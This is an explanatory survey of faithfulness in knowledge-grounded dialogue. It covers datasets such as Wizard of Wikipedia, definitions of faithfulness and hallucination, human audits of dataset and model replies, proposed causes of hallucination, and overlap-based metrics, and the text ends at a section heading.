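# Faithfulness in knowledge-grounded dialogue: getting models to use the knowledge they are given

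## The task and what faithfulness means

Knowledge-grounded dialogue is a natural language processing task in which a language model converses with a person and takes its facts from a supplied text. For each turn, the model receives the conversation so far and a short passage, called the knowledge snippet, and must write the next reply. The snippet is often a single sentence from an encyclopedia. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights also retain facts from training, which researchers call parametric knowledge. A reply may therefore be based on the snippet, on parametric knowledge or on neither, and a user who sees only the reply usually cannot tell which.

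A standard dataset for the task is Wizard of Wikipedia, which Dinan, Roller and colleagues introduced in *Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018). *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021), by Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, includes one of its conversations, about the Tour de France. The history ends with someone asking when the race first took place. The snippet is a Wikipedia sentence saying that the race began in 1903 to raise the sales of a newspaper, *L'Auto*, and that the Amaury Sport Organisation runs it today. The human reply was that the first race "was organized in 1903 to increase newspaper sales of all things", followed by a remark that it had grown quite a bit since. The first part restates the snippet. The remark about growth is true, and few readers would question it, but the snippet doesn't support it.

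### How crowdworkers wrote the conversations

Dinan and colleagues paired crowdworkers to chat as an "apprentice" and a "wizard". The apprentice played a curious learner and saw only the chat. The wizard played the expert and, before each turn, saw about 61 candidate sentences that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia. These came from the opening paragraphs of articles matching the last two turns and the first ten sentences of the article on the conversation's topic. The wizard clicked the sentence most relevant to the reply they wanted to make, then typed the reply. Wizards could also select "no sentence used", which they did 6.2% of the time. The resulting dataset has 22,311 conversations with 201,999 turns on 1,365 topics. For each wizard turn, it contains the history, the chosen sentence and the reply. This human reply is the gold response, the reference for training and testing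 models.

Dinan and colleagues told the wizards not to parrot the sentence and to present its content in a fun and engaging way. The instructions, as the paper describes them, did not forbid adding facts from memory or personal anecdotes. Rashkin and colleagues observe that people embellish when they chat. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) later found unsupported content in most of the wizard replies they audited.

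Two other datasets recur in this literature. *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) presents CMU-DoG, a set of 4,112 conversations about Wikipedia articles on 30 films, in which one or both workers could see the article. *Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) presents TopicalChat, a set of about 11,000 conversations on eight broad topics between partners with no fixed roles, who read material from Wikipedia, Reddit and the *Washington Post*. When only one CMU-DoG worker had the article, the instructions barred that worker from using personal knowledge beyond it, whereas TopicalChat workers could tag a message's source as "Personal Knowledge".

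### What the training objective rewards

A language model has no separate slot for evidence. In the set-up of Rashkin and colleagues, the input is one sequence: the snippet's tokens $e$, then the history's tokens $x$, with a marker for each speaker. When the sequence grows past 1,024 tokens, they cut earlier turns. The model then goes through the gold response $y_1 \dots y_n$ from left to right and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy:

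$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, e)$$

Each term is a penalty for one token. The penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the gold token a probability of 0.9, and about 3 if the probability was 0.05.

The snippet $e$ occurs in this formula only as something the model may condition on. No term compares the reply with the snippet. An identity makes the consequence visible:

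$$\log p(y \mid x, e) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log \frac{p(y \mid x, e)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The first term on the right measures how well the model predicts the gold response from the history and its parametric knowledge, without the snippet. The second measures how much the snippet raises the probability of that response. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses the second term alone as a measure of faithfulness. Cross-entropy depends only on the sum, so a model can reach the same loss whether the second term is large or zero.

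In the Tour de France reply, a model that hasn't memorised the date might give "1903" a probability of 0.05 without the snippet and 0.9 with it (these numbers are invented). The penalty would drop from 3 to 0.1, so training pushes the model hard towards using the snippet. A model that has memorised the date gives it 0.9 either way, so using the snippet doesn't reduce its penalty. The snippet doesn't help predict the reply's remark that the race has grown, but the loss still falls when the model learns to produce remarks of that kind.

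So likelihood encourages use of the snippet only where the snippet helps predict what the human wrote. How much it helps varies. Dinan and colleagues report perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, for which lower is better. On topics that also occurred in training, a model without any knowledge text scored 41.8, and their best model with the wizard's own sentence scored 23.1. On new topics the figures were 87.0 and 32.8, a larger gain, as one would expect if the weights hold less useful information about those topics. On TopicalChat, however, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that giving a relevant sentence to a small Transformer (the standard network design for language models) raised perplexity from 29.8 to 33.8. The sentence made the model worse on the measure that training optimises, even though its replies shared more words with the gold responses.

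More training also cannot stop a model from learning to ignore its snippet, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people wrote each reply to a given history and snippet. If wizards ignore their snippet in some share of turns, the ideal model under this objective ignores it just as often. *Low-Resource Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2020) points out that even the speaker who holds the document often writes utterances unrelated to it, for instance by echoing the previous turn. Dziri, Milton and colleagues note more generally that such models are built to mimic the distribution of their data and are not necessarily designed to be faithful.

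### Choosing a snippet and using it

A complete system must find a snippet before it can use one. *Controllable Factuality in Document-Grounded Dialog Systems Using a Noisy Channel Model* (2022) treats the two steps as separate probabilities. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the whole document collection and $\hat{d}$ for the best match in it,

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx p(\hat{d} \mid x, \mathcal{D})\; p(y \mid x, \hat{d})$$

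The first factor is retrieval and the second is generation. According to the same paper, models of this kind produce a significant number of incorrect outputs even when they receive the right document, so better retrieval alone cannot eliminate these errors. Faithfulness concerns only generation, with the snippet taken as given.

That is partly for convenience, because the "right" snippet is hard to identify. Eric, Chartier and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Sentence Knowledge Selection in Open-Domain Dialogue*, asked 40 annotators to mark every relevant sentence for 20 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. Agreement on whether the wizard's own sentence was relevant was 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A larger round with 798 conversations found an average of eight relevant sentences per turn. In 160 of the 697 conversations where the wizard's sentence was among the candidates, it fell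 below the threshold for relevance. A model being tested for faithfulness may therefore have to use a snippet that most people would not have picked.

### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

The most widely borrowed definition comes from Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, who built a benchmark by having crowdworkers rewrite unfaithful wizard replies. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the snippet, taken as a set of facts, and $u$ the reply. Then $u$ is faithful to $\mathcal{K}$ if and only if

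$$\exists\, \Gamma \subseteq \mathcal{K},\ \Gamma \neq \emptyset,\ \text{such that } \Gamma \models u$$

The symbol $\models$ stands for entailment, which means that $u$ is true in every possible situation where all the statements in $\Gamma$ are true. Under this demanding standard, a reply with four supported claims and one unsupported claim fails as a whole, because the fifth claim could be false even when the snippet is true.

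$\Gamma$ must be non-empty so that a faithful reply rests on at least one fact. Logical entailment alone does not guarantee this, because a remark that says too little to be false follows from any snippet. In practice, annotators give replies such as "That's nice" a separate label, "generic".

Practice is looser than the formula in other cases too. In one FaithDial example, the user asks whether the wizard surfs, and the snippet only describes the sport. The original wizard said it loved surfing. In the rewritten reply, the wizard explains that it is a bot and cannot surf, then passes on what the snippet contains. Taken literally, the formula would rule out this reply, because a sentence about surfing does not entail that the speaker is a bot. But FaithDial's rules call for such replies, since the wizard is supposed to admit ignorance when the snippet lacks the answer.

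Researchers also disagree about whether the conversation history counts as support for a reply. FaithDial's set-up includes the history, but its condition for faithfulness mentions only the snippet. Nandwani and colleagues instead require that the snippet and history together entail the reply, because many replies make no sense alone. "Yes, in 1903", for example, is a claim about the Tour de France only when read with the question. Their rule also lets a model repeat a fact that the user supplied. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) evaluates replies on FaithDial with an automatic judge whose prompt allows facts from either source. The same reply can therefore pass one test and fail the other, so scores from the two are not directly comparable.

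Factuality is agreement with the world. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, define it with the same formula as faithfulness, but with world knowledge in place of the snippet. They add a theorem that every faithful reply is factual, but not the reverse. A faithful reply is sure to be factual only if the snippet is true. If the Wikipedia sentence had misprinted 1903 as 1930, the reply "in 1930" would have been faithful but false.

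Hallucination here means content that the snippet does not support, which Dziri and colleagues count as hallucination "even if it is true in the real world". Nandwani and colleagues reserve the word for false or fabricated information, so under their definition a reply can be unfaithful without being a hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) use the word for both, distinguishing "factuality hallucination" from "faithfulness hallucination".

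Four invented replies to the Tour de France question show how the properties come apart.

| Reply | Does the snippet support it? | Is it true? | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1903, as a way to sell more newspapers." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "In 1903, and Maurice Garin won it." | Not the winner | Yes | Yes |
| "In 1913, as a way to sell more newspapers." | No, it contradicts the date | No | Wrongly |
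| "It is currently run by the Amaury Sport Organisation." | Yes | Yes | No |

The reply about Garin is the contested one. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) isolates this case in question answering. A test of faithfulness flags an answer if the reference text does not support every claim in it. A test of factual correctness flags an answer only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood. The two tests therefore give different results when a correct answer adds a true claim that the reference does not support.

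Yang and colleagues think it is too restrictive to penalise a model for adding true statements that are not in its source. They argue that this makes replies monotonous and that a model should be free to state correct things it has learned elsewhere. Rashkin and colleagues observe that no available training objective ensures that a model is truthful, so they aim for the more limited goal of fidelity to a document one already trusts. The choice between these positions depends largely on whether anyone can tell a model's true additions from its false ones as it writes. Yang and colleagues rely on the model's own confidence for this. Checking a reply against a snippet requires only the snippet, which is a considerable practical advantage when the snippet is a company's refund policy. Valjakka and colleagues criticise faithfulness labels in open-domain question answering but accept that faithfulness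 is often the proper target in tasks built around supplied evidence.

### Why a faithful reply can still be a bad one

The last reply in the table is faithful but useless, because it does not respond to what the user just said. Dziri and colleagues label such replies "uncooperative", after the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Rashkin and colleagues give a real example in which a user says that riding a unicycle is amazing and that they have no sense of balance themselves. The snippet is about unicycles in activities similar to mountain biking, and a model steered towards faithfulness simply recited it.

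Informativeness, the amount of relevant content from the snippet that a reply conveys, can conflict with faithfulness. A model can avoid unsupported claims by claiming almost nothing. "Sounds interesting!" is a natural reply in almost any conversation, but it conveys nothing from the snippet. Copying the whole snippet conveys every fact in it, including those nobody asked about. Efforts to improve faithfulness can also make replies less fluent. Nandwani and colleagues found that when they favoured tokens that the document made more likely, the model sometimes picked words from the document that made the reply ungrammatical.

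Some turns require the model to infer something it cannot copy from the snippet. In another of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether the boxer George Foreman invented the grill named after him, and the snippet credits the concept to Michael Boehm. A good answer is "No, it was Michael Boehm", but the snippet doesn't contain the word "no". GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, answered yes and named Boehm in the same sentence, both with and without the controls meant to make it faithful.

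## What human audits found in datasets and model replies

A model trained to maximize likelihood learns to imitate the human replies in its training data, so it matters how often those replies keep to their knowledge snippets. Dziri, Milton and colleagues measured this for Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Annotators read human replies next to the matching snippets and marked what the snippets supported, then read replies from models trained on those datasets.

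### How the annotators labelled replies

The labels follow the BEGIN benchmark from *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021). An annotator first decides whether the reply contains anything the snippet does not support. If it does, the reply is a hallucination, or a partial hallucination when it also contains supported content. If it doesn't, the reply is either generic or entailed, and "uncooperative" is a subtype of entailed. These examples come from Wizard of Wikipedia:

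| Label | Snippet | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Dragons are legendary creatures in the myths of many cultures | Says it isn't sure where dragons come from, then restates the snippet |
| Hallucination | Time-travel stories often involve changing history | Names a Harry Potter story as a favourite version of time travel |
| Partial hallucination | Love covers many emotional and mental states | Agrees with the user about how romance is portrayed, then restates the snippet |
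| Generic | Hard rock began in the mid-1960s | "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
| Uncooperative | Marketing is used to create, keep and satisfy the customer | Recites this to a user who can't find a job |

The reply about love shows how strict the scheme is, because its unsupported part only agrees with something the user had just said. That part would probably meet Nandwani and colleagues' definition, which also accepts support from the conversation history.

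Annotators also labelled what each reply does, using a set of speech acts from linguistics called verbal response modes. Disclosure reveals the speaker's opinions, feelings or experiences, and edification gives objective information. The other labels are advisement, confirmation, question and acknowledgement. A reply's speech act does not determine whether the reply is supported. For example, the dragon reply counts as disclosure because the speaker admits to being unsure, but it is still entailed.

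Two students with a linguistics background labelled 200 randomly chosen training replies from each dataset. *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models* (Dziri, 2023) reports that they trained with the researchers and wrote justifications for 50 of their ratings. Their agreement on the support labels, measured with Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect), was 0.89 for Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.85 for CMU-DoG and 0.83 for TopicalChat. Their agreement on speech acts was 0.78, 0.78 and 0.72, respectively.

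Four crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 more replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. Its snippets average 27 words, compared with 215 in CMU-DoG and 300 in TopicalChat. The workers had passed a 14-question test and a pilot round, and the researchers inspected their work daily. On 500 replies judged by three workers each, agreement was 0.75 for support and 0.61 for speech acts. Both figures are respectable for crowd work but clearly below the linguists'.

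### What people wrote

The linguists found unsupported content in 62.0% of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies. Nothing was supported in 19.7% of the replies, and 42.3% mixed supported and unsupported content. The totals for CMU-DoG (66.5%) and TopicalChat (63.9%) were similar, but far more of those replies had no support (61.4% in CMU-DoG and 46.8% in TopicalChat).

By a rough count from the labels, people used something from the snippet in about 75% of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies, compared with 40% in TopicalChat and 25% in CMU-DoG. Wizards mostly used their sentence and embellished it, whereas the CMU-DoG workers mostly talked about something else. Part of the difference arises because Dziri and colleagues left out turns where the wizard had chosen no sentence.

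The crowdworkers found hallucination in 74.4% of their 4,000 replies, about twelve percentage points more than the linguists found in their random sample of 200. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The two groups probably differed on what counts as hallucination. FaithDial, by Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, later examined a larger set of Wizard of Wikipedia replies and found 71.4% hallucinated and 20.9% faithful. It used the same label scheme and shared several researchers with the audit, so it isn't an independent check on what should count as hallucination. Still, all three counts put the share well above half.

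Disclosure was the most common kind of unsupported content, accounting for 50.9% of hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. Unsupported facts, true or false, were also common. By contrast, more than 70% of entailed replies gave objective information. A model trained on this data is therefore trained on replies that tend to take facts from the snippet and personal talk from elsewhere.

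### What models trained on those replies wrote

The audit covered two models without special controls for faithfulness, GPT-2 and DoHA. GPT-2 read the snippet and history as one sequence. DoHA, built on the pretrained model BART, has separate attention mechanisms for the document and the history. Dziri and colleagues trained or obtained a version of each model for each dataset. They generated replies by nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.6. The linguists labelled replies to 200 test turns per dataset. All figures below are percentages of replies.

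| Dataset | Writer | Fully unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total hallucinated | Entailed and cooperative | Uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | People | 19.7 | 42.3 | 62.0 | 24.1 | 8.5 |
| | GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 81.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| | DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 68.5 | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| CMU-DoG | People | 61.4 | 5.1 | 66.5 | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| | GPT-2 | 75.5 | 6.0 | 81.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
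| | DoHA | 62.5 | 10.0 | 72.5 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| TopicalChat | People | 46.8 | 17.1 | 63.9 | 22.9 | 0.5 |
| | GPT-2 | 70.5 | 8.5 | 79.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| | DoHA | 53.0 | 25.0 | 78.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

GPT-2 hallucinated more than the people it learned from on every dataset. On Wizard of Wikipedia, its total hallucination rate was 19.2 points higher than theirs. The paper's text gives that figure as the increase in full hallucination, which was actually 46.3 points, from 19.7% to 66.0%. People usually combined their embellishments with information from the snippet, while GPT-2 often produced only the embellishment. When asked what it thought of cinematography, with a definition of the term as its snippet, GPT-2 said it was in school for the subject and had practised photography "for over 15 years now". DoHA replied to the same question that it enjoyed "the science and art of motion-picture photography",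 which borrows from the snippet and adds a feeling.

The evidence for amplification is weaker for DoHA. With 200 replies on each side, a difference of less than about nine points could be chance, and DoHA's total rose by only 6.5 points on Wizard of Wikipedia and 6.0 on CMU-DoG. The increase of 14.1 points on TopicalChat is harder to dismiss, as is the doubling of fully unsupported replies on Wizard of Wikipedia. (A third model, which used control tokens to favour the snippet, hallucinated less than people did on Wizard of Wikipedia.)

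The comparison is also flawed because the human replies came from the training data, while the model replies answered test turns. According to Dziri, the Wizard of Wikipedia test turns covered topics absent from training. Some of the increase could therefore reflect unfamiliar topics. Labelling the human replies to the same test turns would have removed this doubt.

On other datasets, a model can also hallucinate less than its training data. In *Is a Knowledge-based Response Engaging?*, Kodama, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2023) studied Japanese conversations in which one person recommends a film to another. They labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each recommendation as coming from either the supplied film information or the speaker's own knowledge, experience and opinions. A trained classifier attributed 27.5% of these words to the speaker in human replies and 10.7% in replies from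 a BART model. The model was trained on the human conversations with the usual likelihood objective, but it generated replies with beam search, which looks for a high-probability reply instead of sampling one.

*Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for OpenDialKG, a dataset that supplies knowledge as short subject–relation–object facts. Of the human replies, 54.8% mentioned names or other entities that neither the facts nor the conversation history supported. Annotators found hallucinations in 21% to 40% of GPT-2's replies, depending on the decoding method. The two measures aren't identical, but they suggest that models trained on imperfect data don't always amplify its hallucinations.

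### The four proposed causes

Dziri and colleagues suggested four reasons why models might hallucinate more than their training data does: exposure bias, the sensitivity of likelihood training to noisy references, sampling, and biases from pretraining on internet text. They tested none of these and acknowledge that they did not investigate the root causes of model hallucination. Evidence on each has to come from other work, much of it on tasks other than dialogue.

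Exposure bias is a mismatch between training and use. During training, the model predicts each token after correct, human-written text, but in use it continues from its own words, which may already be wrong. Once a reply opens with "I've been doing", the model is likely to continue with a personal history, whatever the snippet contains.

The most direct test of whether exposure bias causes hallucination comes from machine translation and predates the audit. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, continued training their models with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations that the model itself has sampled. On text from unfamiliar domains, fluent translations unrelated to the source fell from 35% to 29% in one configuration and from 33% to 26% in another, so most of the hallucinations remained. They also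 found that after the first few tokens, the original model gave tokens in random, unrelated sentences about the same probability as tokens in correct translations, so it had little tendency to recover from a bad start. Minimum risk training also changes what the model is rewarded for, so even this reduction in hallucinations may not be due to exposure bias alone.

Other results on exposure bias conflict. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested a language model by having it continue shuffled or random text, and did not find the accumulating damage that the theory predicts. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora, El Asri and colleagues concluded that errors do accumulate and degrade the text, and that perplexity does not reflect this. In *Thinking Hallucination for Video Captioning* (2022), two training methods designed to reduce exposure bias barely changed a hallucination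 score for video captions (7.01 and 6.98, against 7.02 with standard training). That experiment stayed within one domain, a setting in which Wang and Sennrich also found little hallucination (1–2%). The audited models faced new topics on Wizard of Wikipedia, so exposure bias remains a plausible contributor there, but nobody has measured its share.

The penalty $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$, the probability a model gives a reference, approaches zero, so training pushes the model to give every reference, even an invalid one, a non-negligible probability. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) showed that a few bad references can therefore change a model's behaviour a good deal. Its remedy, loss truncation, drops the training examples with the highest loss, and it improved factual accuracy in summarisation. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained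 Loss Truncation* (2024) later found that a considerable proportion of summaries still contained hallucinations after this treatment, because noisy examples do not always have a higher loss than clean ones.

That limitation would probably be worse in dialogue. Loss truncation treats bad references as outliers, but in Wizard of Wikipedia they are the majority, and "I love that band" is an unsurprising thing for a person to say. Likelihood training on such data readily explains a model hallucinating in about 62% of its replies, but it doesn't by itself explain a rate of 81%.

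*Neural Path Hunter* introduced the conjecture that a model often gives the supported reply the highest probability but goes wrong when random sampling selects a different one. Annotators judged 300 GPT-2 replies for each decoding method. They found hallucinations in 21% of replies with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, 26% with beam search, 32–33% with nucleus sampling at two settings, and 40% with top-k sampling, which draws from the 20 most probable tokens. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) likewise found lower word overlap with the source knowledge under nucleus sampling than under beam search.

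*HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) later tested chat models on conversations from FaithDial at different temperatures, where a higher temperature makes sampling more random. Hallucination stayed fairly stable at low temperatures and then increased sharply. Of the four causes, random sampling has the most direct support in dialogue. But greedy and low-temperature decoding can also make factual errors worse by reinforcing mistaken associations from training, according to the survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026). In the OpenDialKG experiment, a fifth of greedy replies still hallucinated.

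Pretraining bias is the hardest cause to isolate, since all the audited models began from pretrained weights. Luo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They gave eleven chat models the snippet and history and asked for a reply without further assumptions. At a temperature of 1.0, an automatic judge flagged between 2.8% and 10.9% of replies. The judge may have missed some hallucinations, since it flagged 3–10% for five of these models, whereas GPT-4 had flagged 24% of replies collected from the same five. Even 24% is far below GPT-2's 81.2%. The chat models also learned from large amounts of internet text, so such pretraining doesn't inevitably lead to hallucination at the rates in the audit. But they were larger than GPT-2, had been trained to follow instructions and had not been fine-tuned on Wizard of Wikipedia, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

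Cleaner data alone might not eliminate hallucination. Ji, Lee and colleagues' *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites earlier work in which models hallucinated even when the references hardly diverged from their sources.

### Whether opinions should count

About half of what the audit calls hallucination is ordinary small talk, and some researchers think it should not count. In *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment*, Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024) point out that wizards were told to be fun and engaging, and that sharing feelings is one way to do that. They would first set aside sentences that express agreement, suggestions or personal views, and check only the rest against the snippet.

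There is good evidence that people often present knowledge as experience or opinion in conversation. Paranjape and Manning (2021), in *Human-like informative conversations*, annotated 408 turns from recorded telephone calls between strangers and found 111 that conveyed specific knowledge, the sort one could look up. Speakers presented it as an experience in 53% of those turns, as an opinion in 34%, and as a plain factual statement in only 25% (a turn could have several labels). Listeners seem to like replies that include the speaker's own contributions. In Kodama and colleagues' study, raters gave human replies containing the speaker's own knowledge or opinions 3.31 out of 5 for engagingness, against 3.07 for replies without them, a small but statistically significant difference.

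But the raters in that study were asked whether they would like to talk to the person who wrote the reply. A dialogue system isn't a person, so a user who believes its claim to fifteen years of photography experience has been misled about who is speaking. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues take this view in FaithDial, where the wizard is explicitly a bot. People rated models trained on the repaired replies as more engaging, so dropping the invented persona doesn't necessarily make a system dull.

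This reply works for experiences but less well for opinions. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) asked crowdworkers whether a machine could truthfully say various lines from dialogue datasets. The crowdworkers judged about 14% of the wizard turns to be impossible for a machine. Disclosure hallucinations make up roughly 32% of Wizard of Wikipedia replies in the audit (50.9% of 62.0%), so the objection that a bot has no experiences may cover less than half of them. The estimate is rough because Gros and colleagues sampled only about 100 turns and asked raters to imagine either a futuristic humanoid robot or a chatbot from 2027, which may have made the raters generous. Still, "science fiction is an amazing genre" is a different sort of claim from "I'm in school for cinematography". A snippet couldn't show it to be true or false, and many users wouldn't take it as a report of anything.

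Opinions are hard to set aside automatically because people put facts inside them. Kamei and colleagues' best classifier, for example, wrongly exempted from checking a sentence that began with "I don't know" and went on to state that bamboo is the fastest-growing plant in the world. It is more practical to keep the audit's two sets of labels and report unsupported disclosure separately from unsupported facts. Even if we accept the objection completely and remove every disclosure, about 30% of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies still count as hallucinated. That is half the headline figure, but still a lot for a dataset meant to teach models to use their sources.

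### Where unsupported content comes from

Comparing a reply with a snippet can show that a claim is missing from the snippet, but not that it came from parametric knowledge. For each human reply, the wizard selected one sentence from about 61 on the screen, so an "unsupported" fact may have come from one of the others. Possible sources of a model's unsupported claims include pretraining, the fine-tuning conversations, the dialogue history and a misreading of the snippet. GPT-2's claim to have a career in photography is unlikely to be recalled knowledge and looks more like an imitation of how wizards talk.

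The labels also don't record whether an unsupported claim is true. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models, doesn't count content as a hallucination if it agrees with any part of the training data. Annotators who see only a snippet and a conversation can't apply that definition, because they don't know what the model was trained on.

Annotators mark a reply as entailed if it matches the snippet, even if the model had memorised the fact. The snippet may therefore have made no difference to some of the 11.7% of GPT-2 replies that were entailed and cooperative.

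## Automatic measures of snippet use, tested against human judgement

Trained annotators are too slow and expensive to use for every version of a model, so researchers mostly score replies automatically. Some measures compare the reply with the gold response, and others compare it with the snippet. Only comparison with the snippet measures faithfulness directly, because most gold responses in Wizard of Wikipedia contain unsupported content themselves. This comparison is hard to automate because the number of words a reply shares with its snippet is not a reliable sign of whether the snippet supports it.

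### Overlap with the gold response

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of a reply's word sequences also occur in the gold response. Let $p_n$ be the share of the reply's $n$-word sequences that occur there, $|r|$ the number of words in the reply and $|g|$ the number in the gold response. Then

$$\text{BLEU-}N = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{\,1-|g|/|r|}\right)\cdot (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}$$

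The exponential lowers the score of replies that are shorter than the gold response. ROUGE, which comes from summarisation, starts from recall, the share of the gold response's sequences that the reply contains. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems.

These measures helped pick the finalists in one track of the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9), a competition in which systems answered travellers' questions from short FAQ entries. Each system had to recognise that a question needed an FAQ entry, find the right one and write a reply. *Unstructured Knowledge Access in Task-oriented Dialog Modeling* (Chaudhary, Dzodzo and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the competing systems. In the paper's example, a user asks whether a hotel accepts children. The gold response begins "Kids of all ages are welcome as guests of this establishment" and then offers to make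 the booking. The system replied "Children of any age are welcome at The Lensfield Hotel" and made a similar offer. Both give the same answer, but only four of the 16 words in the system's reply occur in the gold response ("of", "are", "welcome" and "the"). Ten occur in the snippet, which the system had copied.

Gold overlap can also stay fairly high when the facts are missing. Chaudhary and colleagues' system scored 0.39 on BLEU-1 when it ranked the right snippet first and 0.25 when it hadn't retrieved that snippet at all. Stock phrases, such as an offer to book, probably account for much of the remaining overlap. BLEU-4, which requires longer matches, fell proportionally much more, from 0.119 to 0.026.

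Crowdworkers then rated the finalists from 1 to 5 on accuracy, meaning agreement with the reference snippet, and on appropriateness, meaning how naturally the reply continued the conversation. *Beyond Domain APIs* (2021) compares the human ranking with the automatic ones using Spearman's correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.65 for BLEU-1 and 0.86 for the share of turns where a system picked the right snippet, so finding the snippet predicted human ratings better than matching the gold wording did. The team behind *Learning to Retrieve Entity-Aware Knowledge and Generate Responses with Copy Mechanism* (2020) came second on the automatic measures and fourth with the human raters. For the following year's challenge, DSTC10, *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10* (2023) reports no correlation, or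 even a negative one, between gold overlap and human judgement.

### Overlap with the snippet

The simplest alternative counts words that the reply shares with the snippet. Let $m$ be the number of shared words, $|r|$ the length of the reply and $|e|$ the length of the snippet. Then

$$P = \frac{m}{|r|}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{|e|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{|r|+|e|}$$

$P$ is lexical precision, which falls when a reply adds words that aren't in the snippet, so it tracks unsupported additions. $R$ is lexical recall, which rises as the reply conveys more of the snippet, so it tracks informativeness. $F_1$ combines them, so a low value can mean either that the model added too much or that it conveyed too little. Papers usually report all three as percentages.

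*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* introduced the name Knowledge F1 for this $F_1$ when $e$ is the text that the human speaker used. Knowledge F1 measures overlap with the model's own snippet if the model receives that same text, but if it retrieves a different text, a reply faithful to that text can score badly. The paper also defines Rare F1, which compares the reply with the gold response but counts only infrequent words, so that matching words like "the" and "is" doesn't raise the score.

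ROUGE-L can also compare a reply with a snippet. It uses the same formulas but replaces $m$ with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other.

The George Foreman grill example from Rashkin and colleagues shows what these measures miss. Its 13-word snippet is "the concept for the grill was created by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". Both replies below answer the question of whether Foreman invented the grill.

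| Reply | Correct? | ROUGE-L precision | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois" | No | 6/10 | 6/13 | 0.52 |
| "no, it was michael boehm" | Yes | 3/5 | 3/13 | 0.33 |

The wrong reply shares six words with the snippet in order, from "by" to "illinois", and the right reply shares three, "was michael boehm". Both have a precision of 0.6, but the wrong reply has higher recall, and therefore higher F1, because it also names the inventor's town and state, which the question didn't ask for. Plain word overlap gives the same figures here. Whether a reply says "yes" or "no" determines whether it is right, but doesn't affect the scores because neither word is in the snippet. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that lexical precision has a similar weakness, since a reply that drops "not" from its source can score highly while stating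 the opposite.

A high Knowledge F1 isn't always desirable. On Wizard of Wikipedia, repeating the snippet word for word scores 100, while human replies score 35.9. BART scored 61.2 when given the sentence the wizard had selected. It used more of the snippet's wording than people do, which may or may not make its replies better. On CMU-DoG, where the documents are long and the chat is loosely related to them, human replies scored only 5.2.

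Still, overlap with the snippet can reveal problems that overlap with the gold response does not. In the same experiments, giving one BART-based system 25 retrieved documents instead of five improved its ordinary F1 against the gold response but lowered its Knowledge F1. Human annotators found factual errors in 21.5% of its replies with 25 documents and 17.0% with five. This is consistent with the drop in Knowledge F1, but the annotators judged only 100 replies per system, so the difference could be due to chance.

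### Entailment classifiers and Q²

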